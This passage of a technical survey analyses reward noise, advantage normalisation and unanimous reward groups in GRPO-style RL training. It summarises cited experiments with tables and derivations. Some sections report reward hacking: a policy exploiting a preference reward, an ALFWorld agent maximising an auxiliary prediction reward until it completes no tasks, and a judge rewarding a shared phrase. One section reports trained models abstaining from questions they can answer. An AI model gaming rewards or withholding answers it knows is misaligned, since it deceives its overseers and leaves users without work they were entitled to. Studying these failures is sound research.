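Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem with the additive error model. Write each score as true quality plus an error, rᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ, where the errors have variance τ². Let V be the variance of true quality among the responses to one prompt. If the errors are independent of quality, the variance of the scores is about V + τ², and the normalised advantage is

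Aᵢ ≈ (qᵢ − q̄) / √(V + τ²) + (eᵢ − ē) / √(V + τ²)

where q̄ and ē are the group's averages. The first term is signal and the second is noise. The squared advantages in a group always average 1, and the share of that total which comes from noise is about

τ² / (V + τ²)

If the standard deviation of true quality is twice that of the errors, noise makes up 20% of the total variance. Noise makes up half when the two standard deviations are equal, and 99% when that of quality is a tenth that of the errors. The advantages have the same overall size in all three cases.

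By this account, the division does no harm for a single prompt, because it scales signal and noise by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. It does harm when a batch combines prompts. Suppose τ is 0.1 for two prompts, and the standard deviation of true quality is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With only the mean subtracted, the second prompt has tiny advantages, and noise makes up 2% of the summed squares over both prompts. After the division, both prompts carry equal weight, and the noise share rises to 50%.

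Li and colleagues tested this with a learned reward. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt scored by a standard pairwise reward model. They ran GRPO and two variants that also rewarded diverse responses, each with and without the division. One variant measured diversity by word sequences and the other by meaning. GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks.

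| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, length-controlled | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% |
| Quality × diversity of word sequences | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% |
| Quality × diversity of meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% |

In each cell, the arrow points from the run with the division to the run without it. Five of the six comparisons favour dropping the division, and the one exception is well within its margin of error. This is the most direct evidence on learned preference rewards, but it does not isolate noise as the cause. Nobody measured τ, each setting had one training run, and removing the division also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

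*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result, also with graded rewards. In its example, the division gives a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In a diagnostic run, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak on validation data. That version multiplied all advantages by 6, which compensates for their smaller size without changing the balance between prompts.

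On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, Li and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation made little difference. *Many Right Answers* gives a reason. With eight responses and rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of any group with both right and wrong answers lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division can change the weight of one such group relative to another by a factor of at most 1.51. A reward model's scores can be arbitrarily close together, so for them the factor has no upper limit.

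### A lower bound on the variance

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put the effect in terms of gradients. Their paper is mainly about models whose reasoning stops depending on the prompt, but an appendix proves a bound for normalised advantages. Let K be the number of responses, τ² the variance of the reward noise, and R the variance of the observed rewards for the prompt. Then

expected squared error of the gradient ≥ (1/K) × (τ²/R) × E‖∇ log π(y | x)‖²

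The last factor is the average squared length of the gradient for a single response. With τ² fixed, a smaller R gives a higher floor, which Wang and colleagues describe as growing in proportion to 1/R. This growth is limited because R includes the noise: it equals V + τ², so it cannot fall below τ². The ratio τ²/R, which is the noise share from the additive model, therefore cannot exceed 1. As the true differences between responses vanish, the floor rises to a fixed level.

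The proof also defines noise as the variation in score when the same response to the same prompt is scored again. That fits a judge whose verdict changes between runs, or an environment with random outcomes. A frozen reward model always gives the same response the same score, so by this definition its τ² is zero and the bound is vacuous. The reward model's errors still differ between responses, and the additive model above covers them.

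### Whether advantages explode or vanish

Researchers seem to contradict each other about what happens when rewards are nearly equal. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *REINFORCE++* that the standard deviation approaches zero, "causing the advantage to explode". Wang and colleagues write that low reward variance makes advantages collapse towards zero.

The two papers describe different formulas. Wang and colleagues' main analysis subtracts the group mean from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and the resulting difference shrinks along with the spread of the rewards. Hu and colleagues describe GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. This multiplies the difference by one over the standard deviation, which grows without limit as the spread shrinks. In the example with scores around 2.00, the multiplier is about 141, and it turns a difference of 0.01 into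 an advantage of 1.41.

The advantage itself stays within bounds. Suppose one response has advantage a. The other G − 1 advantages must sum to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(G − 1). All the squares together add up to G, which gives

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and therefore a ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit on the size of an advantage is 1.73 for a group of four, 2.65 for eight and 3.87 for sixteen. Near-ties thus produce advantages of ordinary size, and exact ties produce zeros. Training code adds a small constant, often one millionth, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero in an exact tie. The constant shrinks the advantages in a near-tie only if the spread of the scores is about as small as the constant.

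The table compares three groups under three ways of computing advantages. The last column uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 for the whole batch.

| Scores | GRPO | Mean subtracted only | Mean subtracted, then divided by the batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |
| 2.01, 2.00, 1.99, 2.00 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | +0.01, 0, −0.01, 0 | +0.02, 0, −0.02, 0 |
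| 3, 2, 1, 2 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | +1, 0, −1, 0 | +2, 0, −2, 0 |

### Dropping the division, or dividing over the whole batch

When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, Dr. GRPO keeps the advantages small, which is desirable if the differences are noise. However, the size of every advantage then depends on the scale of the reward. A reward model whose scores spread over ten points gives advantages ten times as large as one whose scores spread over one point, and the spread may change during a run.

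Hu and colleagues designed REINFORCE++ to avoid this. Its group variant subtracts the group's mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the results over the whole batch, which may hold 1,024 responses. (It also subtracts the batch's mean, but that is zero once each group sums to zero.) Because all groups share one divisor, the prompts have the same relative weights as under Dr. GRPO, and only the overall scale differs. A near-tied group's advantages stay small as long as other groups in the batch have a wider spread. If nearly all groups were near-tied, the shared divisor would be tiny too, and dividing by it would scale the noise back up to full size.

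Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate, because the divisor depends on the reward it divides. An unusually high or low reward widens the group's spread and so reduces its own advantage. For eight normally distributed rewards, the leading term of their formula makes the scaling factor about a fifth smaller for a reward two standard deviations from the average than for an average one. The effect disappears as more rewards are used to compute the divisor. The proof treats every reward as correct, so it does not address noise.

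In experiments, dividing over the batch seems to give a real but modest gain. Hu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with Python. The batch version averaged 24.1% over five competition sets, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. They also cite another team's scaling study, which used 16,000 GPU-hours of training and found batch-level division "slightly superior" to GRPO's.

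Their test with a learned preference reward is less informative about the division because it compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE++ that samples one response per prompt and has no group baseline. The two scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a chat benchmark. GRPO's reward rose faster and its policy moved much further from the reference model, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking.

### Small differences that deserve magnifying

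The division helps when small reward differences are real. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with error-free rewards, modelling the policy on each prompt with a single adjustable number. With error-free rewards, the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes was useful: after 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

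Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a failure with an actual language model in *GDPO*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using the sum of two rewards. One, between −3 and 3, measured whether the call was correct. The other was 1 if the response followed the required format and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
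|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as before but never learned the format. The paper attributes this to instability. The scales of the two rewards suggest a more specific explanation, which the experiment did not test. Correctness could separate two responses by up to 6 points, and format by only 1. In groups where all calls were equally correct, only format differed, and GRPO's division scaled that difference up to the size of a correctness difference. Without the division, those groups had little weight compared with groups that differed in correctness. The division magnifies noise in the same way, but here the small difference was a reliable signal.

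GDPO keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately. It normalises the correctness and format rewards separately within the group, adds the results, and then divides over the batch. This also restores a distinction that GRPO loses. With two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives total rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71. GDPO gives the second pair −1.41 and +1.41, because one response beat the other on both rewards. The paper calls GRPO's loss of such distinctions a "collapse" of advantages, although none of them is zero here.

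Normalising each reward separately is risky when the rewards are noisy. If one of them is a reward-model score that hardly differs between the responses, normalisation puts its noise on the same scale as a clear difference in correctness. GDPO's results do not test this because they come from rewards that a program could check.

### A small extra reward that took over training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, documents a case in which the division ruined training through a reward that looked too small to matter. The policies were language models acting as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. Because successes were rare, Wang added a reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next. Each step earned

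0.1 × (current prediction score − previous prediction score)

with prediction scores between 0 and 1. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, so the extra reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 in total, a hundredth of the reward for success.

The trouble arose in groups where every attempt failed. Call the coefficient λ (0.1 here) and let sᵢ be what attempt i earns before multiplying by it. If one leaves aside a small penalty for invalid actions, each total reward in such a group is a constant plus λsᵢ. The standard deviation is then λ times that of the sᵢ, and the advantage is

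(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the sᵢ. The coefficient cancels. Making the extra reward smaller does not weaken its effect, so long as it remains the main source of differences in the group. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time with no trend, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%.

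Advantages of that size can exceed 1.73, the √(G − 1) limit for Wang's groups of four attempts, because the training code pooled every step of every attempt when it normalised. That gave up to 200 values, and for 200 values the limit is about 14. The limit depends on how many rewards the code normalises together, which is not always the number of responses.

In the main run, with a four-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose to 34%, then fell to zero by step 85. By the end, the agent predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of each episode and completed no tasks. Eleven runs with different model sizes, coefficients and group sizes all collapsed.

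Wang then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The success rates below are averages over the last six checks during training.

| Training set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, with the division | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, with the division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without the division | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without the division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, with the division, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
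| Random reward with the same variance, with the division | 23.4% |

Removing only the division was enough to restore normal training. These averages have a standard error of about 3.4 points, and most set-ups were run only once, so the differences among the three figures near 50% mean little. The gap between 1.0% and 51.6%, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

The prediction reward accurately measured something other than success. When success did not vary, the division magnified this reward, which then determined the whole update. The random reward cut the success rate by about half. It is closer to reward-model noise because the policy could do nothing to increase it. In this experiment, magnified noise severely slowed learning, but total collapse occurred only with a magnified reward that the policy could learn to increase.

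Wang also tried normalising the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does, and capping its contribution. Two runs avoided collapse but scored 27.9% and 32.1% in a larger final evaluation, below the matching runs without the prediction reward. When Wang switched off the division 70 steps into a collapse, the advantages shrank from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but the success rate stayed at zero.

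## When all rewards in a group are equal

Advantage collapse in the strict sense occurs when all responses to a prompt receive the same reward. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero, with or without division by the standard deviation. The policy learns nothing from these responses, although they took as much computation to generate as those for any other prompt.

When rewards are 0 or 1, a group is unanimous if the verifier marks every response right or every response wrong. This can happen even if the verifier makes no mistakes, but reward errors can make a group look mixed when it should be unanimous, or make a unanimous verdict wrong.

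### How often groups are unanimous

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and the verifier is always right. The chance that all G responses get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Unanimous groups, G = 8 | Unanimous groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that as a policy's success rate p approaches 1, the chance that a group of G samples produces any update is only about G(1 − p). For a group of eight at a success rate of 99%, that is 8%.

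He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured how often this happens. Their Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) is the share of groups in a training batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below one millionth. They trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 competition maths problems, with eight responses per problem. The average rate over training ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest (half a billion). For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model it was 40%, because all responses were wrong in 24.8% of groups and all were right in 15.2%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to write short programs had a rate of 41%.

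These rates are higher than the formula predicts. He and colleagues chose problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model solved 30% to 50% of the time, and at those rates no more than 6% of its groups should be unanimous. Even if the success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share would be 2/9, or 22%. Many problems must therefore have had success rates close to 0% or 100% during training. Learning can explain the all-correct groups but not the all-incorrect ones, so the success rates used to choose the problems may have been rough estimates.

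### What the early rate predicts

He and colleagues then asked whether the rate early in a run predicts how the run ends. They trained 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes, and compared the average rate over the first 100 steps with final accuracy on MATH-500. The correlation was −0.785, so the early rate accounts for 62% of the variance in final accuracy (R² = 0.617). The fitted line is

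final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early rate

A run with an early rate 10 percentage points higher thus ended about 3 points lower on average.

This makes the rate a convenient warning sign, since training code already computes the standard deviations. But unanimous groups may not have caused the low accuracy, because the runs differed in ways that affect both. A small model fails more problems, so it has more all-wrong groups, but it would probably score lower on the final test even if every group had been mixed. Very hard problems also both raise the rate and lower accuracy. Group size is a cleaner comparison because it changes the rate without changing the model or the problems. Going from two responses to eight lowered the rate from 52% to 20%, and accuracy rose, but that gain could also come from the better baseline and additional responses that a larger group provides.

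He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the collapse rate from 46% to 8%, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5. They conclude that a low collapse rate is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

"Necessary" may also be too strong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition maths. About 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss. The team had already drafted the order to stop the run when they noticed that the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

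Reward noise makes the rate of equal-reward groups even less useful as a diagnostic. A verifier that decided by coin flip would bring the rate below 1%, but the policy would learn nothing from its rewards.

### Reward models that barely separate responses

A learned reward model rarely produces exact ties, so its Advantage Collapse Rate would be close to zero. But its scores can still be nearly equal, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this slows training however accurate the model is. Accuracy here means the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. A model whose scores all lie between 0.500 and 0.501 can have perfect accuracy, but its reward variance is tiny.

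Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem gives a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and this limit grows in proportion to

V^(−1/3)

If V is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. The result holds for any reward one measures, so the true reward improves slowly too.

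The proof has two steps. The first is that low variance means a small gradient. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

(r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x)

where r̄ is the expected reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this average cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y | x). That does not settle the matter, because a gradient that starts small could grow quickly. The second step rules this out. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the policy is on a wide plateau and cannot leave it soon.

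A further theorem compares two reward models for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly, but training with it can still take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. The second misranks almost every pair but scores one good response much higher than the rest, and training with it raises the true reward quickly.

The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and about a fifth of the prompts in a standard preference dataset. An existing high-quality reward model provided the "true" reward in place of human judgement. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. They built a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

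| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence, because there were only six models and one was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and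 accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance helps only if the differences between scores track real differences in quality, because errors also spread the scores. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. In longer runs with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

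The theorem concerns the raw reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would scale up differences between nearly equal rewards to full size, whether those differences are accurate or just noise.

### What moves the policy when advantages are zero

When all advantages are zero, the reward contributes nothing to the update, but any other terms in the loss still do. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model. An entropy bonus, if there is one, pushes the policy to spread probability over more tokens. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly, and the optimiser's momentum keeps moving them in the direction of earlier steps for a while.

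The KL penalty gains weight relative to the reward even when only some groups are unanimous. If the code averages the loss over all groups, the reward's gradient scales with the share of mixed groups, while the KL penalty applies to every response. With 45% of groups unanimous, the penalty has 1.8 times as much relative weight as it would if every group were mixed. The KL term can also keep the reported loss changing after the policy has stopped learning from rewards, so Verma recommends logging the shares of all-right and all-wrong groups separately from the loss.

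Verma also lists a more severe failure, in which the policy collapses into 256 tokens of garbage while the average reward and its spread go flat. The one-line entry gives no data and attributes the collapse to constantly zero advantages, which leave the KL penalty as the only gradient and drive the policy to a single string. This explanation is doubtful because the KL penalty is smallest when the policy matches the reference model, so on its own it should pull the policy back towards ordinary text. The suggested remedies are a response limit that suits the model, a stronger prompt or a larger model, all of which help the policy earn some reward. The responses may already have been degenerate or cut off, and this may have caused the uniform rewards.

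A policy can collapse in much the same way without a KL penalty. In another of Verma's runs, a 14-billion-parameter model was learning to repair software, with a reward for passing tests and no KL penalty. Almost every attempt failed, and within 30 steps the model's outputs had shrunk to about four tokens. Groups in which every attempt failed have no policy gradient, so something else must have caused the collapse, perhaps the few groups that contained a success.

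### Policies that learn always to abstain

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse a case in which the KL penalty loses its hold along with the reward. The setting is a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns

m = q − λ(1 − q)

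on average, which is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, a rational agent would answer only when it is at least 82% sure.

Gradient training can miss this solution completely. Suppose the policy first decides whether to answer, and let a be the probability that it does. The model computes a from a number v by the logistic function, and v₀ is the reference model's value of v. The forces on v are then

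reward: a(1 − a) × m

KL penalty: −β × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a), which approaches zero as the policy stops answering. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the penalty's pull on a policy that answers 0.1% of the time is about 56 times weaker than on one that answers half the time, although the first policy has drifted much further.

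The collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, abstaining is an action the policy takes during training, and the prompts share parameters. Because the parameters are shared, penalties on hard questions also reduce the probability of answering easy ones. If every prompt had its own parameter, the policy would learn approximately the right threshold. The average reward starts negative and rises towards zero as the policy stops answering, so the training curve misleadingly looks like progress.

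Che and colleagues reproduced this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. The median stayed at 1.000 in control runs that set the advantages from the hard questions to zero but kept the KL penalty. At the end of a collapsed run, the reward's gradient on a fixed test batch was zero and the penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward's gradient in the matching control was 108.

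In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after giving no answers for roughly 6,000 steps, so the state is not always permanent. In all of these experiments, the model's first token had to be either answer or refuse, so free-form refusals remain untested. The training questions were also chosen so that answering all of them would lose points.

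The rewards in this analysis were correct, but errors would make the collapse easier to trigger. If a checker flips 10% of its marks, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time appears to have an 82% success rate. With λ = 4.5, answering it would only just break even.

Group normalisation can also cancel the effect of the designed penalty. Once the policy answers less than about one time in eight, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer. A lone answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the value of λ, so the threshold for answering moves from 82% to 50%.

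Che and colleagues propose requiring the model to answer every question during training and to state its confidence, which has its own reward. The developer applies the threshold after training. In three runs with the smaller model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

### How noise hides unanimous groups

Random flips turn many all-wrong groups into mixed ones. If the policy cannot solve a prompt and each mark flips independently with probability 10%, the chance that all eight marks stay at 0 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The other 57% of these groups contain at least one false success. About two-thirds of those contain exactly one, which gets the maximum advantage of +2.65. If there are two, each gets +1.73.

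Suppose the policy never solves half of the prompts in a training set and solves each of the others 50% of the time.

| | Hopeless prompts | Prompts solved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, perfect verifier | 100% | 0.8% |
| Unanimous groups, 10% of marks flipped | 43% | 0.8% |
| Share of the mixed groups, 10% flipped | 36% | 64% |

The noise cuts the overall Advantage Collapse Rate from 50% to 22%, but in 36% of the mixed groups, the rewards now differ only because of noise. A developer watching only the collapse rate would mistake this for a healthier run. Under GRPO, these noise-only groups also account for 36% of the squared advantages, because every mixed group has the same total. Dr. GRPO gives less weight to lopsided groups, so their expected share is 26%.

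The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 90% of the prompts were hopeless, noise would account for 84% of the mixed groups. Only false positives matter for hopeless prompts, so a rule-based checker that never accepts a wrong answer would add no false signal. The language-model judge described earlier, which accepted a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, would create at least one false success in 96% of hopeless groups if its errors were independent. But errors within a group are often correlated, and if all eight marks flipped together, the group would remain unanimous and have no effect.

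Larger groups make the problem worse. With 16 responses and a 10% chance that each reward is flipped, 81% of groups with no correct response receive mixed rewards, and a lone false success gets an advantage of +3.87. Increasing the group size is a sensible way to find rare successes when the verifier is accurate, but with a noisy verifier it also produces more false successes.

Prompts that the policy always answers correctly have the opposite problem. In 57% of their groups, the verifier marks at least one correct answer wrong. If it marks only one wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

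If the flips are redrawn each time, these updates have no consistent direction and mainly slow learning, whereas persistent errors push the policy in the same direction every time.

### Discarding unanimous groups

DAPO, a training recipe that builds on GRPO, includes a step called dynamic sampling. This step discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ. He et al. compared it with other methods on a seven-billion-parameter maths model, running each method three times.

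| Method | MATH-500 | Share of responses used | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0× |
| Drop unanimous groups, no resampling | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0× |
| DAPO's resampling | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO (described below) | 74.1% | 100% | 1.0× |

The first three results have standard deviations of about 1.5 points, so the evidence here for resampling over dropping the groups is weak. GRPO's 100% is also misleadingly high, since the responses in its unanimous groups have no effect.

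Che and colleagues prove that, in general, discarding unanimous groups and resampling leaves the expected reward gradient per generated response unchanged, because a unanimous group contributes zero whether the code keeps it or discards it. Each training step becomes larger and takes more compute, and because the KL penalty acts once per step, it becomes weaker relative to the number of responses generated. In their setting, resampling therefore cannot stop a policy from drifting towards silence.

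The same argument applies to noise. Resampling fills the whole batch with mixed groups, but it does not create the false signal in the example above, because 36% of the mixed groups were already noise under plain GRPO. With a perfect verifier, filling a batch of 100 mixed groups would take about 202 prompts, and all 100 groups would be informative. With 10% flips, it takes only 128 prompts, but 36 of the groups are noise.

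### Adding virtual rewards

He and colleagues propose a different repair, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). It keeps the unanimous group and adds made-up rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation. No responses correspond to these rewards, so they affect the update only by shifting the advantages of the real responses. The method acts when the batch's collapse rate exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training. The number of virtual rewards is

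K = G × √ACR, rounded up

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of G. For k = 1 to K, their values are

- 1 − k/(K + 1) if all real responses were marked right
- 0.1 × (K − k + 1)/K if all were marked wrong

With a collapse rate of 40%, AVSPO adds six virtual rewards (K = 6) to a group of eight responses. If all eight are right, the virtual rewards run from 6/7 down to 1/7. The 14 rewards then have a mean of 0.786 and a standard deviation of 0.295, so each real response gets an advantage of +0.73. If all eight are wrong, the virtual rewards run from 0.1 down to 0.017, and each real response gets −0.73. The two advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign because normalisation cancels the factor of 0.1, just as it cancelled the coefficient of the small prediction reward in the ALFWorld experiment. In effect, AVSPO gives every response in a unanimous group the same advantage, positive if they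 are right and negative if they are wrong, with a size between 0.35 and 0.81 for groups of eight.

This departs from the GRPO gradient, and He and colleagues bound the difference. If no single response has a gradient ∇ log π(y | x) longer than B, the two updates differ by at most

B × √(K/G) × ACR

so the bias disappears if unanimous groups become rare. They also show that its average direction is sensible. Lowering the probability of sampled failures raises, on average, the probability p of a correct answer. For an all-wrong group the expected update is

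|A| × ∇p / (1 − p)

When the policy has almost no chance of solving a prompt, ∇p is close to zero, and so is the expected update in the formula. But individual updates are not zero. Each one lowers the probability of eight particular wrong answers, and the network's parameters determine where that probability goes. On these prompts, AVSPO therefore adds noise even when the verifier is perfect.

Reported average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than with GRPO, depending on the model. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model rose from 58.6% to 67.2%, and the difference held across five repeated runs. Using virtual rewards only in all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, while using them only in all-right groups gave 60.8%. On the programming task, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.7%.

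The comparison has a weak baseline, though. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the seven-billion-parameter maths model scored 86.3% before training, 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% after AVSPO. Five of the six AVSPO-trained models did worse on this benchmark than before training. Part of the drop may come from the evaluation, since each untrained model's score was the better of its results from two prompts. Even so, some of AVSPO's advantage may be that it lowered scores less than an unusually harmful GRPO run did.

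Much of the headline reduction in the collapse rate, from 28–45% to 11–18%, may also come from how collapsed groups were counted. When He and colleagues applied virtual rewards only to all-right groups, the share of such groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, although reinforcing right answers should make them more common. The most likely explanation is that the count includes the virtual rewards, which make a group's rewards unequal even when all its answers are right.

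### Changing the reward or the baseline

Graded rewards can also prevent ties, by giving a nearly correct answer more reward than a completely wrong one. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to judge whether a source supports a claim and to explain its verdict. With a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, the model did not improve over 350 training steps. Training with a graded reward that also scored the explanation raised the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 64.9 to 69.0.

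The paper attributes the stall to advantage collapse, because typically five to seven of the eight responses scored 0. But those groups contain both successes and failures, so GRPO still gives them nonzero advantages, with +2.65 for a lone success and +1.29 for each success when there are three. If every prompt had the initial 37% success rate that Yuan and colleagues report, all eight rewards would be equal in only about 2.5% of groups. The graded reward helped, but probably not mainly by breaking ties.

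Song and colleagues calculate the baseline from a different set of responses. Their policy answers, receives written criticism and answers again, and it learns through training to give the improved answer on the first attempt. If all eight second attempts are correct, subtracting their own mean reward gives each an advantage of zero. If three of the eight first attempts were correct, subtracting the mean reward of those attempts instead gives each second attempt an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. The update is then zero only when all the first attempts are correct too.

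### When the unanimous verdict is wrong

Independent random errors almost never cause a verifier to misjudge every response in a group. If it has a 10% chance of misjudging each answer, the chance that it accepts eight wrong answers out of eight is one in a hundred million. When a verifier does misjudge a whole group, the cause is nearly always an error that affects all the responses in the same way. For example, a judge model may accept any response that opens with a certain phrase, or a checker may reject every answer written as a fraction.

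When a wrong verdict makes all rewards in a group equal, plain GRPO gives every response zero advantage, while DAPO discards the group and replaces it. Neither method reinforces the error at that step, but both lose any training signal a correct verdict would have provided.

When all rewards in a group are equal, AVSPO uses the shared reward to set the sign of the advantage, even if that reward is wrong. If a judge accepts eight wrong answers because they share a phrase, all eight get a positive advantage, and the phrase becomes more likely. If a checker rejects eight correct answers because they are written as fractions, all eight get a negative advantage. This may teach the policy to write decimals if it already does so occasionally, but if it never does, the update only makes correct answers less likely.

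AVSPO handles independent errors better. Under the flip model, the observed success rate is ρ⁺ + Jp, and its gradient is J∇p. If J is positive, He and colleagues' argument about the average direction still holds, with the update scaled by J. Their experiments used only deterministic checks on maths and code, and they leave noisy human feedback to future work.

The protection that GRPO and DAPO get from ignoring unanimous groups is also limited. If seven of eight responses contain a phrase that the judge scores highly, the group is mixed, so those seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, even if it is the only correct answer.

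## How a reward error spreads through a learned value model

Under PPO, a wrong reward distorts the advantages of the response that received it. The critic also trains on that reward, so part of the error enters its later predictions and distorts the advantages of other responses.

### One wrong reward in one response

Suppose the reward for a response of T tokens is wrong by an amount e. The reward arrives with the last token, so if the critic's predictions stay fixed, only the last one-step error changes:

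δ_T = (r_T + e) − V(s_T)

GAE shrinks this change by a factor of γλ for each token further back, so the advantage of token t changes by

(γλ)^(T−t) × e

With γ and λ both at 1, every token's advantage is off by the full reward error e, regardless of response length. With λ lowered to 0.95, the last token gets the full error, a token 14 places earlier gets about half of it, and a token 100 places earlier gets 0.6%. The correct part of the reward shrinks at the same rate, so lowering λ does not filter out errors, and the advantages of early tokens come to depend almost entirely on the critic.

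The correct reward for the made-up four-token response from the first section is 0. The table shows how its advantages change if the verifier gives it 1 instead. In each cell, the arrow points from the advantage under the correct reward to the advantage under the wrong one.

| Token | V(sₜ) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
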